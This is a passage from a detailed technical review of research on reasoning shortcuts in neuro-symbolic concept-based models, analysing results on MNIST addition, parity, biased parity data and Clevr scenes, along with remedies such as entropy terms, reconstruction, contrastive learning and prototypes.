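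Nothing in the architecture enforces these gaps, so Bortolotti and colleagues checked a trained model. They trained a CBNM on addition for 150 epochs, reaching an average negative log-likelihood of 0.0884 on the test set, or a typical probability of about 0.92 for the correct sum. Extremality held for 95% of the 4,665 combinations of two digit pairs with different sums. The largest violation was 0.00138, so hedging could raise the top probability by at most about 0.14 percentage points.

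The violations are small, but the check is limited because it tests a model after training. The theorem would be a more useful guarantee if every head that training might plausibly produce satisfied the condition. The check also tests extremality itself rather than the two conditions on the weights, which are more demanding.

A SENN falls outside the theorem, since it has no single function $\omega$ from concepts to labels.

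### The results

The table gives the average scores on addition. Every model's collapse was 0.01 or less, so all of them used practically all ten values.

| Model | Labels | Digits | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog (true rule given) | 0.98 | 0.99 | – |
| CBNM | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| SENN | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| DSL | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| DPL\* | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| bears\* | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.67 |

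The CBNM learned to read digits and add them without labels for individual digits. It did as well as DeepProbLog, which had the addition rule from the start. This shows that having to learn the rule does not by itself lead to wrong concepts.

SENN scored 0.80 on digits, although Bortolotti and colleagues write that every model except bears\* scored at least 0.90 on concepts and 0.75 on the rule. They say bears\* scored lower because it sacrifices performance for better-calibrated uncertainty. The runs varied by about 0.07, which is too little to explain the gap between SENN and CBNM.

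SENN's digit accuracy was 0.84. If it needed both digits to get the sum right, and its errors were independent, it would predict only about 71% of the sums correctly, but it predicted 97%. Some information about the sum must therefore reach the label by another route, either through the relevance scores, which the model computes directly from the image, or through the exact probabilities of the digits. The risk that a SENN will bypass its concepts is real, although this model's digit accuracy was far better than chance, so it did not ignore the digits completely.

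The rule score of 0.75 is harder to interpret, since it is unclear which relevance scores the test used.

### Training without the entropy term

The CBNM's success depended on the small entropy term in its training objective, which rewards an extractor for using all its values about equally often. The appendix of the conference paper reports results without this term, as well as results for versions with full supervision for 20% of the concept combinations, such as pairs of digits.

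| CBNM version | Labels | Digits | Collapse | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With entropy term | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Without entropy term | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 20% supervised, with entropy term | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| 20% supervised, without entropy term | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.02 |

Without the entropy term, the digit score fell to 0.74 and the rule score to 0.37, but the label score stayed at 0.98, so checking only the labels would not have revealed either drop.

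This combination would be impossible if the extractor passed on only its most likely digit. The model got about 20% of the digits wrong even after the best matching, and if an extractor always gives just two digits the same label and passes on only that label, the head can get at most 82% of the sums right. The head must therefore have used the exact probabilities to tell apart digits with the same most likely value. This leakage accounts for a large part of the model's accuracy here.

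The rule was also worse than the misread digits alone would suggest. If two of the ten digits were wrong and every pair containing them gave a wrong sum, 64 of the hundred pairs would still be right, but the head got only 42 right. It had probably learned to add the extractor's mixtures and was then tested on unmixed digits.

The results with 20% supervision are surprising. With the entropy term, the extra labels left the digit score at 0.99 but reduced the rule score from 1.00 to 0.67. Without the entropy term, the head got only 12 of the 100 digit pairs right, when answering 9 every time would get 10. Yet the whole model correctly predicted 92% of the sums on the test images.

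Bortolotti and colleagues do not explain this. In theory, additional supervision can only remove wrong solutions, so the cause must be in the training. The extractor may have ranked the correct digit first but spread much of the probability over others. The likelihoods fit this explanation. The supervised version with the entropy term had an average negative log-likelihood of 0.70, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.50 for the correct sum, compared with a probability of 0.90 for the unsupervised version. A head that always receives such mixtures only needs the average of many rows to be right, so individual rows can be wrong.

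The likelihood also differs between the two unsupervised versions, although their label scores are the same. It was 0.11 with the entropy term and 0.26 without it, so the version with poor concepts was further from the optimum. But a higher value doesn't reliably indicate worse concepts across models, since DSL had a value of 0.38 with nearly perfect digits. SENN's value of 0.01 can't be an average over the same test images, because 3% of its labels were wrong and each wrong label adds at least $\log 2$, or 0.69, to the total.

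### Nearly perfect labels with the wrong digits

The results do not contradict the theorem, because it applies only to models that reach the maximum likelihood exactly, which no model with a softmax head can do. Bortolotti and colleagues acknowledge this and study heads that come close. A CBNM can predict labels almost perfectly without having nearly perfect concepts, and the theorem does not rule this out.

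One counterexample is the extractor that uses only 0 and 9 and represents the other digits as mixtures of the two. Suppose the head gives each pair of learned values $(a,b)$ the weight $10\,(2y(a+b) - y^2)$ for the sum $y$. For all hundred pairs of digits, this model gives the correct sum a probability of at least 0.9999. That is much better than the trained CBNMs, but the extractor's most likely value is the true digit only for 0 and 9. Larger weights bring the label predictions as close to perfect as desired without improving the digit predictions.

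Extremality does not exclude this model. The four pairs of values it uses are (0,0), (0,9), (9,0) and (9,9). The head gives the correct sum for (0,0) a probability of 0.99995. For the mixtures of (0,0) and (0,9) that stand for a second digit from 1 to 8, it gives the most likely sum a probability of 0.99991. Extremality requires the probability to fall when the extractor outputs a mixture, but it sets no minimum size for the drop, which is only 0.00004 here. Any drop is enough for the theorem, because a probability below 1 is not optimal. The condition offers little protection for a trained model whose label predictions are very good but not optimal.

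The two conditions on the weights are stricter and exclude this head. For the pair (0,0), the weight for the sum 0 is 10 above the weight for 1, but the weight for 1 is 3,230 above the weight for 18. The losing weights are much too far apart, which allows a mixture of 0 and 9 to produce the sums in between. A guarantee for near-optimal CBNMs would therefore need something like the second condition, or a minimum drop in probability for hedged inputs. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) studies a more general form of this question, for models whose outputs are almost the same.

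The entropy term discourages the solution with only 0 and 9, but it depends only on how often the extractor uses each value over many images. An extractor could be uncertain about every image and still satisfy the term by using all ten values equally often. The term worked well for the unsupervised CBNM in experiments, but the theorem does not explain why.

DSL and DeepProbLog protect against hidden information more directly. DSL passes only its most likely digits to its table, so its probabilities can't carry hidden information at inference time. DeepProbLog adds up the probabilities of the pairs with the right sum, so no mixture of 0 and 9 gives any probability to a sum of 7. For a CBNM, rounding the digits before they reach the head would be a simple test. If label accuracy falls sharply, the head was using more than the digits it appears to add.

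## Predicting whether the sum is odd

The parity task uses as many pairs of digits as the addition task, and all hundred combinations occur in training. The only difference is that the model learns from the labels "odd" and "even" instead of the sum. This allows joint reasoning shortcuts, because an extractor does not need to tell all ten digits apart to predict one of two labels. Bortolotti and colleagues trained the same six models on this task, and the table gives the average scores over five runs. Most scores varied by less than 0.1 between runs, but the CBNM's label score varied by 0.18 and DeepProbLog's collapse by 0.15.

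| Model | Labels | Digits | Collapse | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog (true rule given) | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.36 | – |
| CBNM | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| SENN | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.53 |
| DSL | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| DPL\* | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| bears\* | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

All the models predict parity well, but none identifies the digits well. On addition, the CBNM scored 0.99 on digits with the same architecture.

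### Right labels from two values

DSL and DPL\* learned the parity reader, or something very close to it, since their collapse of 0.80 means they used only two values. Alignment matches the parity reader's "odd" value to a single odd digit, say 3. The extractor gets every 3 right, but it also outputs "3" for every 1, 5, 7 and 9. Its precision for 3 is 1/5 and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 1/3. One even digit also has an F1 of 1/3 and the other eight digits have 0, so the average is 0.07, which is both models' score in the table.

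The rule scores also fit this explanation. A parity reader reaches only four of the hundred cells in its table, so training never corrects the other 96. If half of those are right by chance, the table has 52 correct cells. Bortolotti and colleagues correctly describe the rule scores as at best around chance level, but this does not mean the models learned a wrong rule for the concepts they use, because most of the cells being scored were never trained.

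The CBNM probably predicted parity almost perfectly in four runs and failed in one, which lowered its average label score to 0.90. Four runs at 0.99 and one at 0.54 would give exactly 0.90 ± 0.18. Similarly, four runs with a negative log-likelihood near 0 and one near 2.6 would give the 0.52 ± 1.04 in the paper's appendix.

It did so with concepts much like those of DSL. On average the CBNM used 3.4 of its ten values, but it identified only 21% of the digits, about as many as two values allow, so the additional values probably appear on just a few images. The entropy term, which let the CBNM recover the digits on addition, made little difference here. Without it, the CBNM scored 0.98 on labels and 0.08 on digits, with a collapse of 0.72.

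The appendix gives the accuracy of the CBNM's rule as 0.21 ± 0.06, which is almost certainly a copying error. The same value is listed for the CBNM's digit accuracy, and the rule's F1 is 0.54. Half of the 100 pairs have an odd sum, so a rule that classifies only 21 of the 100 pairs correctly can have an F1 of at most 0.35 on either label and an average F1 of at most 0.21 over both. The true accuracy is likely near 0.54.

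DeepProbLog, which is given the true rule, did better than DPL\*, the most similar system, which also reasons with probabilities but learns its table. The digit score was 0.43 for DeepProbLog and 0.07 for DPL\*, and collapse was 0.36 and 0.80. The rule may not account for the whole difference, because the two systems also differ in their code, optimiser and batch size. The rule was also not enough to make DeepProbLog identify the digits. bears\* used most of its values but had a rule score below chance, which the paper does not explain.

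### Why SENN uses all ten values

SENN is the exception among the models that learn their rule. It used nearly all ten values and identified 53% of the digits, compared with about 20% for a model that detects only parity. Some of its values must stand for several digits, or some digits must be spread over several values, because alignment would have corrected any consistent renaming. For example, one value could cover all 9s and the more slanted 7s.

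If SENN's labels depended only on these readings, and each misread digit were equally likely to be mistaken for any of the other nine, it would get about 61% of the parities right, but it gets 99%. Either it mostly confuses odd digits with other odd digits and even digits with other even digits, or information about parity reaches the label through the relevance scores or the exact probabilities. The average scores are compatible with both explanations.

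Bortolotti and colleagues give two slightly different explanations for SENN's low collapse. In the main text, they attribute it to the inference layer's higher capacity rather than to reconstruction, because reconstruction did not help the CBNM in a separate experiment. In an appendix figure caption, they credit both the inference layer's flexibility and the reconstruction penalty.

The argument against reconstruction is fairly weak. In the CBNM experiment, the reconstruction penalty had a weight of 0.01, a tenth of its weight in SENN. The decoder also received style variables, which could have weakened the penalty further.

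"Capacity" is also a little misleading, because the CBNM's table can already represent any rule from two digits to a label. SENN adds a scoring network that takes the image as input, so its labels can bypass the concepts. That removes the pressure to merge digits, but neither the scoring network nor the parity labels train the extractor to distinguish a 3 from a 7. Reconstruction does, since the two digits look different, so it seems plausible that SENN needs both the scoring network and the decoder to perform as well as it does.

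The labels matter too. With the same reconstruction weight, SENN identified 84% of the digits on addition and 53% on parity. If its concepts came from the decoder alone, the two figures should be about the same.

Training SENN and CBNM on parity, each with and without the same decoder, at the same weight and without style variables, could distinguish between the explanations. If SENN still identifies half of the digits without a decoder, the scoring network is the likely cause. If CBNM identifies half of them with a decoder, reconstruction is the likely cause. If only SENN with a decoder succeeds, both the scoring network and reconstruction are necessary. Training another SENN whose scoring network receives the concept probabilities instead of the image would show whether access to the image matters or just the size of the network. The comparison should measure digit accuracy as well as collapse.

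### What a user sees for a 7 and a 2

The following explanations are invented but fit the average scores. Suppose a CBNM has learned to detect only a digit's parity, and alignment has labeled its two values "3" and "4". For a 7 and a 2, it shows the digits 3 and 4 and a large weight for "odd" in that row of the table. Since 3 + 4 is odd, a user might conclude that the model did the arithmetic correctly but had trouble with the handwriting. But the model gives the same explanation for a 9 and a 6, and after a few dozen pairs the user would probably notice that the explanations only ever show 3s and 4s.

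Correcting the digits this CBNM predicts can make its answer worse. If the user changes the 3 to a 7 and the 4 to a 2, the head looks up the row for 7 and 2, which was not trained. Its answer is then about as accurate as a random guess, although the original answer was right.

DeepProbLog might explain a prediction by showing a 9 and a 2, whose sum, 11, is odd. Its explanations look more convincing because the rule is correct and the digits vary from pair to pair. But the extractor identifies only 47% of the digits correctly, so if its errors are independent, it gets both right for about one pair in five. Correcting the digits is safe here because the fixed rule gives the right answer for any pair of true digits.

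SENN shows ten probabilities for each image, each with a relevance score. It might give the 7 a probability of 0.8 of being a 9, with a score of +5, and identify the 2 correctly, with a score of +4. SENN gets both digits right for only about 28% of pairs, again assuming independent errors, although this explanation looks like a detailed argument that the sum is odd. The user also can't tell whether the "9" affected the label. To find out, she would have to change the probabilities, keep the scores fixed and see whether the label changes.

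### Remedies that need no concept labels

All of these results already include one remedy, running the same extractor on each image separately. This prevents the extractor from, for example, storing the parity of the sum in the value for the first digit. The remedy removes every shortcut on addition but not on parity, because the parity reader needs only one digit at a time.

Reconstruction adds a decoder that has to rebuild the image $x$ from the concepts $c$ and the style variables $z$. The penalty is

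$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(c,z)}\big[\log p(x \mid c, z)\big]$$

which is high if the decoder gives the original image a low probability. A parity reader tells the decoder only that a digit is odd, so the decoder can't know whether to draw a 3 or a 7. Bortolotti and colleagues cite a proof from *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023), an earlier analysis of reasoning shortcuts, that an optimal extractor must then give different concepts different values. On the parity task, this would remove every joint shortcut, because an extractor that keeps all ten digits apart has the intended semantics.

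However, the proof assumes that the model processes concepts and style separately, which the penalty does not enforce. If the style variables encode the whole shape of the digit, the decoder can rebuild a 7 without using the concepts, and the extractor can continue to merge odd digits. This is a likely reason reconstruction works better in theory than in the experiments, though the low weight of 0.01 may also have contributed.

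Entropy maximisation is the term in the CBNM's training objective that rewards equal use of all the values. Bortolotti and colleagues call it a less targeted but more efficient alternative to reconstruction, which becomes impractical for large images. The term has a loophole on parity because it averages the extractor's probabilities, whereas the digit and collapse scores use only the most likely value. Suppose the extractor gives every odd digit a probability of 0.21 of being a 3, 0.19 of being a 9, and 0.2 each of being a 1, 5 or 7, and treats even digits in the same way. The average probabilities are almost uniform, so the penalty is nearly zero, but only two values are ever the most likely. The labels can still be right if the head gives the same answer for all the odd digits. Whether the trained CBNMs used this loophole is unclear, but it would explain why the term did so little on parity.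 The loophole doesn't work for addition, where the label depends on the exact digits.

Contrastive learning compares altered copies of images. Bortolotti and colleagues crop and resize each image at random, change its colours and blur it. A loss called InfoNCE then rewards the extractor if the concept probabilities for an image are more similar to those for its own altered copy than to those for other images. In its usual form, the loss for image $i$ is

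$$-\log \frac{e^{s(i,\,i')/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s(i,\,j')/\tau}}$$

where $s(i,j')$ is the similarity between the outputs for image $i$ and the altered copy of image $j$, and $\tau$ is a constant that sets how much small differences count.

This loss directly discourages collapse. An extractor that outputs only parity does badly because it gives half of all images the same output. If only identical outputs count as similar, an extractor that uses ten values equally often has a loss $\log 5$ (about 1.6) lower than one that uses two. But the loss doesn't determine which images get the same output. A slanted 7 stays slanted when cropped and blurred, so an extractor can achieve a low loss by separating slanted digits from upright ones.

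### Adding concept labels to the remedies

Bortolotti and colleagues tested the last three remedies on the CBNM, separately and together, while adding concept labels for two digits at a time, first 3 and 4, then 1 and 0, and so on up to all ten. They trained several models for each setting and kept only those with the best label scores on the validation set, so failed runs should not affect the comparison.

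Concept labels improved learning of the digits and the rule, and reduced collapse. The remedies did not further improve learning of either, even in combination, but contrastive learning reduced collapse, both alone and with the other two. In the February 2025 version of the paper, Bortolotti and colleagues also report these tests for DPL\*, with the same overall result.

Labels for a few digits don't solve the problem. An extractor that reads only parity, outputting 3 for every odd digit and 4 for every even one, agrees with all the labels for 3s and 4s. Adding labels for 1s and 0s forces it to distinguish those digits too, but it can still read a 7 as a 3. In the worst case, the extractor learns to read only the labelled digits. A good remedy would make what the model learns from them carry over to the rest, but none of the three remedies did.

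Contrastive learning, like SENN, gets the extractor to use more of its values, but neither makes those values reliably identify digits.

### Prototypes from ten labelled images

A few labelled images can help much more if the extractor has to use them as reference points. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) combine neuro-symbolic models with prototypes. Their prototypes are points in the extractor's output space, unlike the example images that SENN shows. All the systems they test are given the rule from the start, so their method addresses ordinary reasoning shortcuts rather than joint ones.

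The extractor $f$ turns each image into a list of numbers, its embedding. The prototype $\mu_d$ for digit $d$ is the average embedding of the labelled images of that digit. For a new image, the probability of each digit depends on how close the image's embedding $z = f(x)$ is to each prototype:

$$p(d \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(-\lVert z - \mu_d \rVert^2\big)}{\sum_{d'} \exp\big(-\lVert z - \mu_{d'} \rVert^2\big)}$$

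Training has two objectives. The extractor must classify any labelled images not used in the prototypes, and the digits it predicts for unlabelled images must give the right labels under the rule. The model recomputes the prototypes as the extractor changes.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia show that each training step takes into account how close an image already is to each prototype, and they argue that this does not happen in standard networks. However, an ordinary softmax layer has a gradient of the same form. Expanding the squared distance shows why:

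$$-\lVert z - \mu_d \rVert^2 = 2\,\mu_d \cdot z - \lVert \mu_d \rVert^2 - \lVert z \rVert^2$$

The last term is the same for every digit, so it cancels in the softmax. The remaining terms form a linear layer with weights $2\mu_d$ and a constant for each digit. Unlike the weights of an ordinary linear layer, these have to come from the labelled images, so training can't set them freely. Training could change an ordinary layer until its output for "3" meant "odd", but the prototype for 3 is always where the extractor puts a real 3.

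The method was tested on MNIST-EvenOdd. Despite its name, this task labels each pair of digits with their sum, not the sum's parity, and it includes only some of the possible pairs. For example, if 0 appears only with 6 and 2 only with 8, an extractor can classify the first pair as two 3s and the second as two 5s and still get both sums right. The table gives digit scores for three neuro-symbolic systems, including Semantic Loss, which penalises predictions that break the rule, and Logic Tensor Networks, which use fuzzy logic.

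| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Reconstruction | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Entropy | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Labels for all 4s and 9s | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Entropy and labels for 4s and 9s | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| All three | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Prototypes | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

The prototypes needed just one labelled image per digit, ten in total, and reduced collapse to zero in all three systems. Andolfi and Giunchiglia also pretrained ordinary extractors on the same images and more than 150 altered copies, but the digit scores were only 0.39 to 0.55, so the labelled images alone do not explain the reduction.

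They write that the older remedies match the prototypes only when all three are combined, and only for DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks. But their table shows that entropy and labels for two digits were enough for those two systems. In the CBNM parity tests, however, adding entropy to concept labels did not help. This could be because the CBNM had to learn its rule or because its labels were less informative.

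The method depends on an example of every concept. If a concept has no labelled image, the model places that concept's prototype at a random point near the average of the known prototypes. In Kand-Logic, a task with three shapes and three colours, DeepProbLog's concept score fell from 0.94 to 0.65 with one concept unlabelled and to 0.42 with two, compared with 0.25 without prototypes. The gains were much smaller on real driving images, where prototypes from 126 annotated images raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 0.08 to 0.16, and results varied widely between runs.

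Andolfi and Giunchiglia also count the remaining shortcuts and conclude that one labelled image per concept is as effective as labelling every image that contains the concept. But they assume that the extractor already keeps all the concepts apart and can only have misnamed them, so their count excludes shortcuts that merge concepts, which are the main problem on parity.

Their experiments don't include parity or a learned rule, and ten labelled images might not be enough for those cases. Suppose the extractor gives all odd digits the same embedding. The prototypes for 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 then coincide, and the model gives each of these digits a probability of 0.2 for any odd image. This raises the loss if the labels are sums, because the predicted sum is spread over several values, but not if the labels are parities, because all five digits are odd. With only one labelled image per digit, none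 is left over to check for this problem. A second labelled image of each odd digit would expose it, because the model would give the correct digit a probability of only 0.2.

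## Training data that lack some combinations

On the parity task above, the models predicted the right labels with the wrong digits, and the test did not reveal this because every pair of digits had also occurred in training. Bortolotti and colleagues also trained a CBNM on a biased version of the task, where the training data contain pairs of even digits, pairs of odd digits, and pairs with an odd digit followed by an even one. No pair has an even digit followed by an odd one, so the data include 7 and 2 but not 2 and 7. The out-of-distribution test consists only of the 25 missing pairs, for which the correct answer is always "odd".

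### Subtracting one parity from the other

The biased data allow a shortcut that would fail on the full data. The extractor outputs 1 for an odd digit and 0 for an even one, and the head subtracts the second value from the first.

| First digit | Second digit | Concepts | Difference | Correct label | In training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 (even) | Yes |
| Odd | Odd | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 (even) | Yes |
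| Odd | Even | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 (odd) | Yes |
| Even | Odd | 0, 1 | −1 | 1 (odd) | No |

Subtraction gives the right label for all 75 training pairs and the wrong one for all 25 test pairs. Bortolotti and colleagues write that the model outputs −1 for the test pairs, but a CBNM with two labels can't output −1. In practice, the shortcut amounts to the rule "odd only if the first digit is odd and the second is even", which gives "even" for the pair 2 and 7.

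With a plain linear head, this failure is unavoidable. The following derivation is unpublished but takes only one line. As before, let $D(a,b) = r_a + s_b + k$ be the amount by which the logit for "odd" exceeds the logit for "even". For any even digit $e$ and odd digit $o$,

$$D(e,o) = D(e,e) + D(o,o) - D(o,e)$$

All three pairs on the right-hand side occur in training. If the head classifies them correctly, the first two terms are negative and $D(o,e)$ is positive, so $D(e,o)$ is negative and the head predicts "even". A plain linear head that reads every digit correctly and fits the training data perfectly therefore gets every test pair wrong. On the full parity task, such a head could get at most 75 of the 100 pairs right, and the developer would see the problem in its poor training accuracy. With the biased data, the head can reach perfect training accuracy, because training includes only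 the 75 pairs it can get right.

The CBNM that Bortolotti and colleagues tested has a table with separate weights for each pair of digits, so it can avoid this failure, but it isn't guaranteed to. If the extractor reads all ten digits correctly, training determines 75 cells of the table and leaves 25 free. There are $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, ways to fill those cells with "odd" and "even", and only one matches the true rule.

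### Results with four kinds of supervision

Bortolotti and colleagues trained the CBNM with and without labels for all the digits, and with and without supervision of the rule. To supervise the rule, they fed true digits directly to the head and trained it to output the correct label, a method they call knowledge distillation. The table gives F1 scores averaged over five runs. "Seen" refers to the kinds of pairs that occur in training and "missing" to the others.

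| Supervision | Labels, seen | Rule, seen | Labels, missing | Rule, missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| Rule | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Digits | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Digits and rule | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.69 |

The four models perform almost equally well on seen pairs, where the two that fail completely on the missing pairs have slightly better label scores. A developer who chose a model by validation accuracy on seen pairs would pick one of those two.

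The label F1 reported for the missing pairs must be the F1 for "odd" alone, although the appendix describes it as an average over both labels. All of these pairs are labelled "odd", so a single mistake reduces the F1 for "even" to zero and limits the average to 0.5, well below the reported 0.97 ± 0.02. On that reading, 0.97 corresponds to about 94% correct answers, 0.40 to about 25%, and 0.01 to less than 1%. Even with all the digit labels supplied, the CBNM answered fewer than half of these pairs correctly.

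The CBNM's concepts also collapsed on this task when it was trained with task labels alone. The versions listed in the appendix have digit scores of 0.07 or 0.08 and a collapse of 0.76 to 0.80, close to the values expected for a parity reader.

### Why correct digits do not give a correct rule

The reason digit labels are not enough lies in how the table learns. For a training pair with the correct label $y^*$, gradient descent changes the weight for digits $a$ and $b$ and label $y$ in proportion to

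$$\big(\mathbb{1}[y = y^*] - p_y\big)\, p_a\, q_b$$

where $p_y$ is the model's current probability for label $y$, and $p_a$ and $q_b$ are the probabilities that the first digit is $a$ and the second is $b$. For the cell for 2 and 7, the product $p_2\, q_7$ is large only if the first image looks like a 2 and the second like a 7. No training pair does. With a perfect and completely certain extractor, the cell would keep its random starting weights, apart from any general shrinking of the weights, and about half of the 25 cells would be right by chance.

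A real extractor gives some probability to wrong digits, which probably makes matters worse. Suppose it gets a 2 and a 4, and gives the 4 a 1% probability of being a 7. The cell for 2 and 7 then receives about 1% of a normal update towards "even", because 2 + 4 is even. Pairs of odd digits have the same effect if the first looks a little like a 2. An update towards "odd" would have to come from a pair such as 3 and 4. If the extractor gives the 3 a 1% probability of being a 2 and the 4 a 1% probability of being a 7, that update is only 0.01% of the normal size. The small errors therefore mostly push the missing cells towards the wrong answer, which would explain why the model got only about a quarter of the pairs right instead of half.

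The same reasoning may explain why the CBNM without any supervision was wrong on almost every missing pair in every run. A parity reader uses one cell for all 25 pairs, so by chance it would be right in about half the runs. But early in training, when the extractor can't yet tell digits apart, each training pair updates all the cells at once. If the three kinds of pairs are equally common, two thirds of those updates favour "even". With digit labels, Bortolotti and colleagues first trained the extractor on the digits alone, so the head largely skipped this phase.

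Explanations of individual predictions would be more useful with digit labels than without them. For a 2 and a 7, the CBNM trained on digit labels would show a 2, a 7 and a weight in favour of "even", and users would see that the rule is wrong because the sum, 9, is odd. The same mistake is much harder to notice when the user doesn't know the correct rule, such as when grading arthritis from ten findings.

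As with the parity reader, a correct edit can make the answer worse. If the extractor misreads a 2 as a 3 in front of a 7, a user who fixes the digit gives the head a 2 followed by a 7, a combination it was not trained on.

### What each remedy constrains

Supervision reduces the number of solutions by adding conditions to the counting formula. These conditions apply to the map $\alpha$ from true to learned concepts, the map $\beta$ from learned concepts to labels, or both jointly.

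Concept supervision constrains only $\alpha$. It requires

$$\alpha_i(g) = g_i$$

for every labelled concept $i$ and every combination $g$ that has labels. If the labels cover all concepts and all combinations, $\alpha$ must be the identity. Bortolotti and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee the right $\beta$ when concepts are correlated. If two concepts almost always occur together, for example, the head can use either one, whatever the true rule says. In the biased parity task, the correlation is between the parities of the two digits. An even first digit guarantees an even second digit, so the head never has to learn what an odd one would mean in that position.

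Distillation constrains only $\beta$, requiring $\beta(g) = \beta^*(g)$ for every supervised combination. If all hundred pairs are supervised, the head must learn the true rule, but the concepts can still be wrong, as the parity reader's are. Supervising the rule did not help on the parity task with all pairs present, and Bortolotti and colleagues suggest this is because ordinary reasoning shortcuts remain.

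They also note, correctly, that supervising the rule requires no extra labelling if concept labels are available, since each labelled example already contains the true concepts and the label. This helps little with missing combinations, because no labelled example contains a 2 followed by a 7. Someone who knows the rule has to supply those cases, but they don't need images, and 25 lines of text would be enough here.

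Multi-task training constrains $\alpha$ and $\beta$ together. The model has to predict a second label from the same concepts, so that

$$\beta^{\tau}(\alpha(g)) = \beta^{*\tau}(g)$$

where $\beta^{\tau}$ is the part of the head that predicts the second label and $\beta^{*\tau}$ is the true rule for it. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* provides the underlying result for fixed rules: a model that is optimal on several tasks is also optimal on a single task that combines their rules.

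Suppose the second label is the sum of the digits. Every digit still occurs before a 0 in the biased data, and these ten pairs all have different sums, so the extractor must give all ten digits different values. Multi-task training would therefore identify the digits up to relabeling, without any digit labels. But if the second task uses the same images, the 25 missing digit pairs have no examples for either label, and the model can still classify 2 + 7 as even. Bortolotti and colleagues acknowledge that it can also be difficult to find enough tasks that share the same concepts.

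Only full concept supervision combined with distillation over all hundred pairs leaves a single solution. This is also the most demanding option, because the developer needs concept labels and must already know the rule. Marconato and colleagues list the coverage of the training data among four factors that determine whether reasoning shortcuts can occur, and they consider it an open problem to find effective remedies that don't require much annotation.

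Bortolotti and colleagues did not test a simpler remedy for this task. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the developer could train on every pair in both orders, or force the table to use the same weights for 2 and 7 as for 7 and 2. Either change would supply the missing cases without digit labels or the full rule. It would not make the extractor distinguish all the digits, and it works only because someone knows that the order doesn't matter.

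The same symmetry should protect DeepProbLog, which applies the true rule to all pairs. Its extractor processes each image separately, so swapping the images only swaps the learned digits and leaves the answer unchanged. If it answers correctly for 7 and 2, it also answers correctly for 2 and 7, even if it reads the digits as 9 and 4. The missing pairs therefore don't add any shortcuts when the rule is fixed. DeepProbLog's digit score was higher on the biased task (0.59 compared with 0.43), and its collapse fell from 0.36 to 0.08. Both tasks have the same optimal solutions, so the difference must come from training or variation between runs.

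### The unexplained rule score

With full supervision, the CBNM scored 0.97 on the labels of the missing pairs but only 0.69 ± 0.27 on the rule for the same pairs. Bortolotti and colleagues conclude that even this model's inference layer lacks the intended semantics. But if the extractor reads a 2 and a 7 correctly and with confidence, the model outputs the label in the table's cell for 2 and 7, so the two scores should be nearly equal. The conference version repeats the figure without explaining the gap.

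The alignment step may be the cause, though this is an inference that the paper does not report. The step renames the true digits before they reach the head. With full digit supervision, the values already have the right names, so renaming them can only do harm.

The model with only the rule supervised provides some evidence for this. Its head was trained on true digits, so it should score close to 1 when tested on them, at least for the seen pairs, but it scored 0.56 after alignment. If its extractor distinguishes only odd from even digits, it hardly ever uses eight of the ten values, and the evaluation has almost no basis for matching those eight to digits. Matching them at random would make a perfect rule appear correct on about 57% of the seen pairs.

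Alignment is a less convincing explanation for the fully supervised model, whose digits should be easy to match. Confusing 3 with 7 would not matter, because both are odd. If the evaluation uses the same renaming for both positions, swapping one odd digit with one even digit makes 8 of the 25 missing pairs look wrong. No renaming can affect more than 12, so a correct table would have an F1 of at least 0.68. An average of 0.69 with a spread of 0.27 means that some runs scored well below that, so either the evaluation renames each position separately or the table itself contains errors.

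It is also unclear whether the distillation included the missing pairs. The theoretical appendix defines it only for combinations that occur in the training distribution. Leaving out the missing pairs would explain why the model with only the rule supervised scored 0.01 on them. But it would not explain the label score of 0.97 with full supervision, because nothing would have trained the missing cells. If the distillation did include those pairs, the 0.97 would be expected and the 0.01 would be hard to explain. The true rule for all hundred pairs should have protected the rule-supervised model in the same way as DeepProbLog, unless its extractor was passing on mixtures of digits.

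Testing the fully supervised table under the digits' original names, without alignment, would show whether the rule is really wrong. Until then, the label scores are the more reliable evidence on the missing pairs. They suggest that the fully supervised model learned the rule for most of them.

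## Scenes with several objects and driving images

With two digits, a researcher can list all hundred combinations and check each one. Pictures of several objects have far too many combinations for that. Bortolotti and colleagues included one such task in the 2025 comparison, built on the computer-generated Clevr scenes. Each scene shows two to four objects, and each object has one of three shapes, eight colours, two materials and two sizes, which makes 96 possible objects. Models trained on 6,000 scenes and had to sort new ones into three classes:

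- Class 1 contains a large cube and a large cylinder.
- Class 2 contains a small metal cube and a small sphere.
- Class 3 contains a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere.

Bortolotti and colleagues fine-tuned YOLO, an existing object detector, on scenes with boxes marking the objects, and used it to cut each object out of its scene. The concept extractor processes one cutout at a time, so it can't confuse one object's colour with its neighbour's. The detector only locates the objects, and the extractor still has to learn their properties from the class labels.

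A table with a row for every scene would be far too large, so the inference layer first combines the predicted properties into descriptions such as "large cube" or "small yellow sphere", then predicts the class from those. The CBNM uses a plain linear layer here.

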